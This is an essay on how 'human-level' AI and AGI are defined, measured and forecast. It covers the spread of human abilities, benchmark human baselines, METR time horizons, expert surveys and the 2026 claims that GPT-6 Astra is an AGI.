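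Differences can be far larger in skills that only some people practise. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who could at first repeat only the usual seven or so digits. After about 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and remembered 3492, for instance, as a mile time of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the psychologists switched from digits to letters, he could repeat only about six.

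The man in this study did eleven times as well after training as he had before it. A machine that repeats twenty digits is well above human level compared with untrained people, but well below it compared with people who have trained as he did.

### How uneven one person is

A single person can also be good at one thing and bad at another. In *Examining the range of normal intraindividual variability in neuropsychological test performance*, Schretlen, Munro and colleagues (2003) gave 15 tests to 197 adults without serious health problems. The tests produced 32 scores per person, and the researchers measured the gap between each person's best and worst. The gap ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 standard deviations and was more than 3 in two-thirds of people. Someone with a gap of 3 might outperform 93 per cent of people on one test and only 7 per cent on another.

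These gaps are compatible with the positive correlations behind g. Suppose all 32 scores correlate at 0.5. The factor they share raises or lowers all of a person's scores together, so it doesn't create gaps between them. The remaining variation differs from score to score, and across 32 scores it produces an average gap of about 2.9 standard deviations between a person's highest and lowest. People can therefore have a real general level of ability and still be much better at some tasks than others.

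Gaps are smaller when there are fewer tests, because there are fewer chances of an extreme score. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* (Buczylowska and Petermann, 2018) reports results for 444 Germans who took six tests of skills such as planning, judgement and word-finding. After adjustment for age, only 15 per cent had a gap of more than three standard deviations. But 53 per cent scored more than one standard deviation below average on at least one test. If human-level intelligence required never scoring that low, more than half of these healthy adults would not have it.

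Savants are the most striking cases of uneven ability. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) describes savant syndrome as prodigious talent in someone with a developmental condition such as autism. The British artist Stephen Wiltshire, for example, can draw a detailed view of a city from memory after a short helicopter flight.

Estimates of how common such talents are depend heavily on the definition. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, counted a skill if parents said it exceeded both the person's general level and the level expected at that age. By this standard, 63 per cent of 254 autistic people had at least one, most often an unusually good memory. An earlier postal survey of parents found special abilities in only about 10 per cent of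 540 autistic children. The true figure is also uncertain because parents' reports are weaker evidence than tests.

Savants show why we shouldn't infer a person's or a machine's general level from a single outstanding skill. They also show that a human profile of abilities can be uneven. GPT-5's profile was unusual in which abilities were high and which were low.

### Above the median in everything

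Very few people are better than the median person at every ability, so a machine that was would not be like an average human being. Suppose there are ten abilities and a person's level in each is unrelated to the others. The chance of being above the median in any one of them is a half, so the chance for all ten is (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024.

Human abilities do correlate, which makes all-round ability more common. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5 and the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the answer is one in eleven. To see why, draw eleven random numbers for each person from the same bell curve centred on zero. Ten of them, Z₁ to Z₁₀, belong to one ability each. The eleventh, Z₀, is a handicap that affects all ten abilities. The person's level in ability i is:

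Xᵢ = Zᵢ − Z₀

Half of the variance in each ability comes from the shared handicap, so any two abilities correlate at 0.5, as required. The median of each ability is zero, so a person is above the median in ability i when Zᵢ is greater than Z₀, and above it in all ten only when Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so this happens for one person in eleven.

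The result depends on how strongly the abilities correlate. The six German tests correlated at only 0.25 on average, and if ten abilities correlated at that level, about one person in 38 would be above the median in all of them. Higher standards exclude many more people. With correlations of 0.5, about one person in 620 would be in the top 10 per cent for all ten abilities, and about one in 100,000 would be in the top 1 per cent for all ten.

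A machine that scores just above the median in all ten abilities would thus have a better-balanced profile than ten out of eleven people. It would not necessarily be more intelligent than them, since many of them would easily beat it at whatever they do best. But calling it merely average means comparing it with a different person on each test.

### Which humans a definition has in mind

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that the definitions from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all compare machines with humans without saying which humans. The comparison could be with the best person at each task, someone chosen at random, an average, or humanity as a whole. Other definitions name a reference class, but the classes differ widely.

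The median adult is the least demanding standard of "human level" in common use. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a higher one, a well-educated adult. In the OECD survey, adults with a university or similar qualification scored 33 points higher in literacy than those who stopped after upper secondary school, who scored 43 points higher than those who never finished it. "Well-educated" could describe either of the first two groups.

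Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, compare machines with skilled adults, meaning those who have the skill in question. To judge a machine's English writing, for instance, they would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. They propose five levels of AI performance:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
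| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

(*Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls the fourth level "Exceptional".) A system that reaches a level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, is an AGI at that level. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI. They thought OpenAI's definition of AGI corresponded to level 4 and several other well-known definitions to level 2.

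The scale is useful because it lets people say that a machine is an AGI by one standard and not by another. But its Competent level is set at the median skilled adult, and the share of adults who count as skilled changes from task to task. Most adults in an English-speaking country can write English, so the median writer is close to the median adult. If only one adult in a thousand can interpret a chest X-ray, the median person with that skill is better at it than 1,999 adults out of 2,000.

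So perhaps nobody is Competent across the full range of tasks. Most people have never learned most specialised skills, so if the list includes enough of these skills, no individual would reach the skilled median on most of it. Morris and colleagues recognise that people's abilities are uneven but that people are still generally intelligent, which is one reason they don't expect a machine to pass every test. They decline to say what percentage it should pass.

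Some definitions set the standard at the best expert in each field. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people differ so much at any kind of mental work that "there is no 'human level.'" He reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts. "No human has this type of intelligence", he writes, and he suggests imagining the ten most capable people you know of combined into one, who also speaks a hundred languages and never tires.

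Human careers are too short for anyone to meet this standard. If it takes ten years to reach the top of a field, someone who works for fifty years can reach the top of at most five, a small fraction of all fields, and only if they don't fall behind in the earlier ones while learning the later ones.

The last reference class is humanity as a whole, which can do things that no individual can, such as designing and building an airliner. Using this class means comparing a machine with an organisation of people who divide up the work, check each other and pass on what they know. This standard differs from Morris and colleagues' fifth level, because a machine could beat every person at every task they do alone and still be unable to replace an aircraft manufacturer.

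Both standards are useful. A government that wants to know whether one machine could do the work of a weapons laboratory should compare it with the laboratory. But a machine could fall well short of either standard and still be more capable than anyone who has ever lived, so failing would not be evidence that it lacked human-level intelligence in the ordinary sense.

### How researchers measure human performance

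After choosing a reference class, researchers still have to measure how well its members do. They usually give some people the same test as the machine and report the people's average score, called a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks in which AI systems answer questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

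Kang and colleagues then tested people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. In some trials the picture appeared for only 80 milliseconds, and in others people could look for as long as they liked. They saw the question either before or after the picture. Average accuracy ranged from 67 per cent when people had a glimpse and saw the question afterwards to 81 per cent when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but 6 beat people in the best conditions.

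Few researchers would choose an 80-millisecond glimpse as their human baseline, so this range exaggerates the problem. When people had unlimited time, seeing the question first raised their accuracy by only about five points. The discrepancy on V*, a benchmark that requires finding small details in large pictures, is more troubling. Its published human score is 98.95 per cent, but people in the new study averaged 60.6 per cent on a sample of its questions, even under the best conditions and with only two answers to choose from. They could not zoom in, which may explain much of the difference. A model that scored 80 per cent would be far above or far below human level, depending on which score was used as the baseline.

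Small groups cause a different problem. Even if researchers test eleven people chosen at random, they can be only about 93 per cent confident that the population median lies between the third-lowest and third-highest scores, which may be far apart. They would learn almost nothing about the 99th percentile, because there is only about a 10 per cent chance that the group includes anyone from the top 1 per cent. They would need about 300 people to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

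Researchers rarely choose people at random. They often test colleagues, students or people who sign up on a website for paid studies. The members of the public who played the ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, had all come to a test centre in San Francisco. People recruited in these ways may be better educated than most adults or more used to taking tests, and they may be less motivated than an employee whose job depends on the result. Testing more people of the same kind wouldn't fix either problem.

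The comparison can also be unfair if only one side gets instructions, worked examples or tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same ones. They note that if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory.

Which tools the person should have, however, depends on the purpose of the comparison. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose safety should be compared with that of a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. Likewise, an employer considering replacing a bookkeeper with a machine should compare the machine with a bookkeeper who has a spreadsheet, but a psychologist comparing the arithmetic of the two should take the spreadsheet away.

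*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline, how they recruited them, and what qualifications and available resources those people had. Developers who give no human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. These details would let readers recognise a poor baseline.

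### Google DeepMind's ten percentiles

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose replacing the single human score with the distribution of people's scores. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

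The method has three stages. Researchers first test the machine on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions it has not seen before. They then give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages, each with a margin of error. For example, a machine might beat 95 per cent of people at reasoning and 20 per cent at learning.

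This is clearly better than just claiming human-level performance, because it specifies the comparison group and shows weaknesses that an average could hide. It also makes scores in different faculties easier to compare, because the 70th percentile always means scoring higher than 70 per cent of the sample.

Researchers still have to choose how to combine several tasks into one score for each faculty, and which population to sample. A machine's percentile could be very different in Finland than in Chile. Burnell and colleagues leave out adults who didn't finish upper secondary school, which raises the standard. They do this because they want to compare machines with people whose knowledge and abilities are fully developed, which often takes formal education.

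They interpret some of the possible profiles too simply. They write that a system scoring below the median in one or more faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. That may well be true, but if the ten faculties correlate at 0.5, ten people in eleven also score below the median in at least one. They describe a system above the median in all ten as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample. It would match half of the sample in each faculty taken separately, but at the same correlation only one person in eleven scores above the median in all ten. To compare a machine with individual people, researchers could also report what share of the sample scores at least as well as the machine in every faculty.

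The profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems. In March 2026, Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where Burnell and colleagues saw the largest gaps.

In November the company launched a benchmark with a different aim. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a test of reliability with 544 prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the questions are simple, everyday ones, meant to test whether models answer them correctly every time.

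Reliability matters to anyone who depends on a machine, but people make careless mistakes too. Someone who gets each easy question right 99.5 per cent of the time has about a 7 per cent chance of answering 544 of them without a mistake. A machine that makes a few mistakes on such a test may still be as reliable as most people, and researchers can find out only by giving people the same test.

### The gap between people and other animals

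One reply is that differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and other animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has long argued that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. If so, "human level" could be a useful phrase even though people differ, just as "the height of a house" is useful to a pilot even though houses vary in height.

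The reply helps when the question is about an ability that nearly all people have and other animals lack. Adults in the lowest literacy group of the OECD survey, about 9 per cent of the total, can mostly read short, simple paragraphs and tell whether a sentence makes sense. Nim, the chimpanzee researchers taught to sign, never learned grammar. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can understand sentences, explain a plan or learn from being told doesn't need to decide whether to compare it with a person at the 50th or the 90th percentile.

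For a hospital deciding whether to let a machine read X-rays, the differences that matter are those between doctors, because most adults can't read X-rays. The experts who would have to verify an AGI declaration under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would also need to know which people to compare the machine with, since it might outperform the median adult at most work years before it outperforms skilled professionals.

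From an engineer's point of view, the differences between people can be large, depending on the ability. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat an amateur in a chess tournament, but it took another thirty years for a machine to beat the world champion in a match. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the best models went from scoring almost nothing to beating the median successful player in about six months.

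Yudkowsky's scale also ranks all minds in a single order. This works fairly well for mice, chimpanzees and people, but not for a machine that is beyond Einstein in some abilities and below the least able adult in others. The size of the gap between people and chimpanzees doesn't help us place such a machine on the scale.

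## How the definition of AGI changes forecasts

In 2023, AI researchers estimated an even chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, and an even chance that machines would do every job better than people by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though the two events sound almost the same.

### Every task or every occupation

The dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 people with recent publications at leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For the other definition, 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", which exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines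 without human help could do every occupation better than people and at a lower cost. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

If an occupation is the sum of its tasks, full automation of occupations can't come later than high-level machine intelligence, because machines that did every task better than people could also do everything a receptionist or a surgeon does. Full automation could come earlier, since many tasks, such as packing for a family holiday, aren't part of any occupation.

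Earlier surveys produced the same puzzling order, in which machines could do every task decades before all jobs could be automated. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected the first by 2061 and the second by 2138. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

Perhaps the researchers doubt that doing the tasks amounts to doing the job. Someone who reads "every task" may picture the items on a list, without the decisions and emergencies between them that come to mind when imagining a surgeon's week. If so, the gap reflects how much work they think such a list leaves out.

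Grace and colleagues mention several other possible causes. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, people were asked to consider four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may make automation seem harder. Some may also have assumed that occupations include physical work and tasks do not, or predicted when employers would adopt the machines even though they were told not to.

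The explanation about physical work fits poorly with the jobs that people named as the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, and no manual trade was in the top five, though respondents may have been thinking of their own profession. The way the researchers asked the question is a more plausible cause, because it had a large effect even when the definition stayed the same. People asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

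Researchers could test these explanations by giving both groups the same instructions and having both consider the same four jobs first. If most of the gap remained, doubt about whether jobs are sums of tasks would become a much better explanation.

A clear definition doesn't guarantee a good forecast, either. The same survey put the chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years at 50%. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved after three years.

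### A forecast of agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a more recent survey, from April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition fixes the professional's performance at its 2025 level, so people who improve at their jobs by using AI don't raise the standard.

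The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Someone who gave the experts' median answers would see a 40 per cent chance (half of 80 per cent), rather than an even chance, that a panel will agree by 2050 that AGI has arrived. The experts' 75 per cent date was 2065, which gives an overall chance of 60 per cent by that year. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent between those dates, perhaps around 2057. These dates are for agreement, and a panel could take years to agree about a machine that already exists.

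This definition is easier to meet than "every task" because it leaves out physical work and up to a tenth of each occupation's other tasks, and the machine may cost more than a person. The experts also answered after more than two years of further progress, yet their date was three years later than the one in the 2023 survey. The 90th percentile may be a higher standard than "human workers", which doesn't specify which workers the machine is compared with. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, and its members had to allow time for agreement. Differences between published forecasts can therefore have little to do with how easy each definition is to meet.

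It is safer to compare answers from one panel in one survey, because differences in who answered and when can't explain the gap between them. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The date for AGI was twenty years later. The survey report's definition of AGI is not quite consistent, though, because a footnote describes AGI as outperforming the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

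Other forecasters list tests instead of relying on a panel's opinion. The forecasting website Metaculus opened two questions based on such lists in 2020. The easier one requires a single system to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the maths section of an American university entrance exam, and explore every room in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a model car from a kit.

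Such rules make it much easier to settle who was right. But a machine could pass all the tests in the easier question and still be useless in an office. The harder question has a different problem, because a machine that could do all office work would fail it if its robot could not handle screws reliably. The forecast for the harder question might therefore change because of news about robots, even if nobody's expectations about AI doing office work had changed.

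### How METR measures progress

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, makes it possible to work out how much a change of definition matters. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software. METR averages the times of those who succeed, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

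P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A model's two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them out. A receptionist's month consists mainly of tasks that take a few minutes, so a month-long horizon might be far longer than the job requires, and a machine that had one might still lack something else the job needs.

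Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's figures for November. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the time until a model reaches a longer horizon H, in hours, is:

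months = 3.6 × log₂(H / 27)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. That is 2.6 doublings more than 27 hours, so a model would reach it in about 9.5 months, in September 2027. A 2,000-hour year of work is 6.2 doublings more than 27 hours, so a model would reach it in about 22 months, in October 2028.

These dates depend heavily on the rate. In a January post about the limits of the method, METR (2026) gave 2030 for a 167-hour horizon, based on a doubling time of six to seven months. The definition was the same, but the faster rate brings the date forward by more than two years. The rate also doesn't have to continue. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a much smaller improvement than going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks, even though both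 are doublings.

### Changing what counts

Many employers need a machine that succeeds more than half the time. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In April, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was an hour and a half, an eighth as long. With that ratio, b in the formula for the curve is two-thirds. The horizon must double three times to close the gap, so if the ratio stays the same, requiring 80 per cent success delays every forecast date by about 11 months.

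With the same curve, the horizon at 99 per cent success would be about a thousandth of the horizon at 50 per cent. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes. The delay would be three years. METR warns that nobody can yet measure success this precisely. Doing so would require about 300 very varied tasks of each length, and if 2 per cent of them were faulty, no model could score 99 per cent.

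Retrying helps a model less if there are some tasks it always fails. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on each attempt at that last third was 50 per cent, three attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50 to 62.5 per cent. The rate would rise to 87.5 per cent if the model had an independent 50 per cent chance on every attempt at every task. With GPT-5's pattern of results, no number of attempts would raise it above about 67 per cent, which matters if the definition of AGI requires 80 per cent.

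The kind of task makes an even bigger difference. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer through its screen, as a person would, than for software tasks, partly because the models were poor at processing images. If the gap is still 40-fold and horizons double at the same rate, these tasks are about 19 months behind software. The table below combines this gap with the stricter requirement for success.

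| What the machine must do | Assumed horizon in November 2026 | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable software tasks, 50% success | 27 hours | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| Checkable software tasks, 80% success | 3.4 hours | July 2028 | August 2029 |
| Visual computer tasks, 50% success | 40 minutes | April 2029 | May 2030 |
| Visual computer tasks, 80% success | 5 minutes | March 2030 | March 2031 |

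The dates are illustrations, not predictions. A hundredfold gap would make the dates in the last two rows about five months later, and models may have closed part of the gap since METR measured it. But two people could accept every assumption about progress behind the table and still give dates two and a half years apart for "a month of work".

Errors in measuring the horizon matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. At the current rate, an error that large shifts the dates by about four months. A separate set of machine-learning tasks, described in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours instead of 12, but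 the margins of error overlap, so the difference may not be real.

If the definition of AGI includes physical work, forecasters have hardly any trend to extend. METR put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Reaching 167 hours would take about twelve doublings, or under four years at the current rate for software and about seven years at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. Nobody knows whether either rate applies to robots.

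### Work that is hard to score

METR's 27-hour time horizon applies only to tasks with answers that can be checked. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, though they judged newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. These verdicts can't be turned into a doubling time, so even someone who trusts the trend in software can't yet date AGI under a definition that includes such work.

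Companies have begun to measure how well AI agents do their own employees' work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of very roughly three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. At the same rate of growth, agents' progress on real research work would be about 11 months behind their progress on METR's tasks.

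*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the delay is longer and growing. Naam used METR's trend to estimate the time horizons of the models that OpenAI and Google use internally, then compared the estimates with the companies' own data. At 80 per cent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

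Part of this gap may come from the estimates, which give the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success, about the same as METR measured in November at only 50 per cent. Naam's point about growth matters more. If AI's performance on real work stays a fixed number of doublings behind its performance on tests, including real work in the definition delays AGI by a fixed number of months. If performance on real work also improves more slowly, the delay keeps growing, and the trend on METR's tasks becomes a poor guide to when AI will do whole jobs. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which is happening.

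Even on METR's tasks, it is unclear how long AGI's time horizon would need to be. People can work on a project of almost any length, so METR sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Some forecasters therefore assume that each doubling will take less time than the last. In one model by the AI Futures Project, changing only the assumed size of this speed-up can move the predicted arrival of an "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

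Very long tasks are also hard to define. Most projects that take a person months involve working with others, but METR's tasks do not. A three-year horizon might mean that a machine could finish a three-year project alone, or only with a manager's regular advice. METR says its tests don't determine which meaning is right.

### Whether a date means anything without a list of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this machine is an AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies four things. They are a family of tasks (T), how often each task comes up (μ), a measure of performance (Π), and a budget of resources such as time, memory and tools (B). Majumdar writes the full claim about a machine A as:

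AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

If the claim is undefined without these, a forecast of when it will become true is also undefined. Majumdar thinks "human-level" can't supply them, because people differ too much and there is no agreed mixture of tasks for comparing people.

A machine's score can depend heavily on how performance is measured. Suppose a machine does 90 per cent of tasks perfectly and fails completely at the rest. Its average score is 0.9. Majumdar also considers a measure that ignores a small share of the worst results and takes the lowest score among the rest. This machine scores 1 if the measure ignores the worst 10 per cent of results, but 0 if it ignores only the worst 5 per cent.

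Majumdar concludes that even a tiny change in the mixture of tasks can mean that a machine no longer counts as an AGI. Suppose the standard is an average of 90 per cent, and a machine scores 95 per cent on familiar tasks and zero on unusual ones. If 4 per cent of tasks are unusual, it averages 91.2 per cent and passes, but if 6 per cent are unusual, it averages 89.3 per cent and fails.

Replacing 2 per cent of the tasks with more unusual ones can change whether a machine passes only if its average is close to the standard. The replacement can't change the average by more than two points, so a machine that averaged 97 per cent would still pass. Small changes to every task, such as rewording all the instructions, could lower the average more. The effect on a forecast also depends on how fast machines are improving. If the machine's average were rising by a point a month, the more unusual tasks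 would delay its success by about two months.

Majumdar is right that a date needs a definition, but a vague definition may do little harm when AGI is far away. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 adds about 11 months to a forecast at METR's current rate. Someone who expects AGI in 2061 can ignore that difference, but it matters to a company whose contract changes when AGI arrives if that might happen next year. On this view, people can start with a rough idea of AGI and make it more precise as machines get closer to it.

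That works when the definitions differ only in how far along the same trend a machine has to go. It doesn't work when one definition includes work at which machines improve at a different rate, or for which nobody has measured a rate. Whether AGI includes plumbing could change a forecast by decades, however far away AGI is. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were forecasting events they thought were decades away, and their forecasts for "every task" and "all occupations" still differed by 69 years.

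### What a forecast has to state

A forecast of AGI is usable if someone could later check whether it came true. This requires specifying the tasks, the reference class, how reliably the machine must succeed, how much it may cost, and which tools it may use.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers three of these well. It specifies the work and the share of it that counts, compares the machine with professionals at the 90th percentile in 2025, and limits the cost to five times that of human labour. The cost limit could delay the date at which a machine qualifies as AGI. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3, for example, cost roughly 26 times as much per game as human players were paid per attempt. If office work cost that much more when done by a machine, the machine would not qualify under this definition until prices fell, however good its work was.

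The word "outperform" doesn't specify how reliable a machine must be. Suppose a machine writes better contracts than a good lawyer 49 times out of 50, but the fiftieth contract ruins the client. A client might reasonably say that the lawyer still performs better overall. A forecast could remove this ambiguity by stating how often the machine must do better and how often it may make a serious mistake.

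The definition doesn't cover tools or human help either. Astra came close to full marks on ARC-AGI-3 only with the interface that preserved its reasoning between moves. No model had reached 90 per cent with the standard interface by the end of November. A prediction in March that a model would pass 90 per cent by then would have been right or wrong depending on which interface the forecaster meant.

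## Claims that AGI has arrived

Anyone who announces that AGI has arrived needs to specify the same things as someone who predicts it. In September 2026, two well-known executives announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without defining AGI.

### The AGI era

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing for reporters by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

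Brockman's other remarks were more tentative. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This forecast is about what people will say about a machine, so it could come true because the machine improved or because people relaxed their standards.

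Brockman also told Stratechery that people are valuable "not just because we can do tasks". He was talking about what people are worth, so his remark is consistent with the task view of intelligence and with his company's charter, which defines AGI by work. Someone can believe that people matter for their feelings and still think that their intelligence consists of the tasks they can do.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) reports that his post also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. He was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI".

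*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this as Huang's third such claim. In March he defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but he did not mention that test in September. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that he had described the AGI milestone as senseless on a recent earnings call.

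Nobody had used Astra to build a billion-dollar company when Huang posted, and one analyst told Roytburg that the idea was "a hypothetical". Building such a company would also be a poor test of intelligence, because most intelligent people never do it, and those who do need capital and luck as well as ability.

### Replies to Brockman and Huang

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, since Nvidia sells the chips. When a speaker gives no evidence, listeners can rely only on the speaker's judgement, so it matters more whether that judgement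 is independent, although an incentive doesn't make a claim false.

Marcus had already made a broader objection with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that claims of this kind confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. They wrote the paper before Astra's release, so it doesn't consider Astra's results.

The ARC Prize Foundation had the best evidence of Astra's flexibility, since the model had nearly perfect results in the foundation's unfamiliar games. OpenAI quotes one of the foundation's staff on its launch page calling the model "a meaningful step change". But the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Before anyone solved the games, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard interface,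 where Astra did much worse.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubts that Astra has matched all human cognitive abilities. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he says he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra could not. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but not the claim that it matches them at most tasks.

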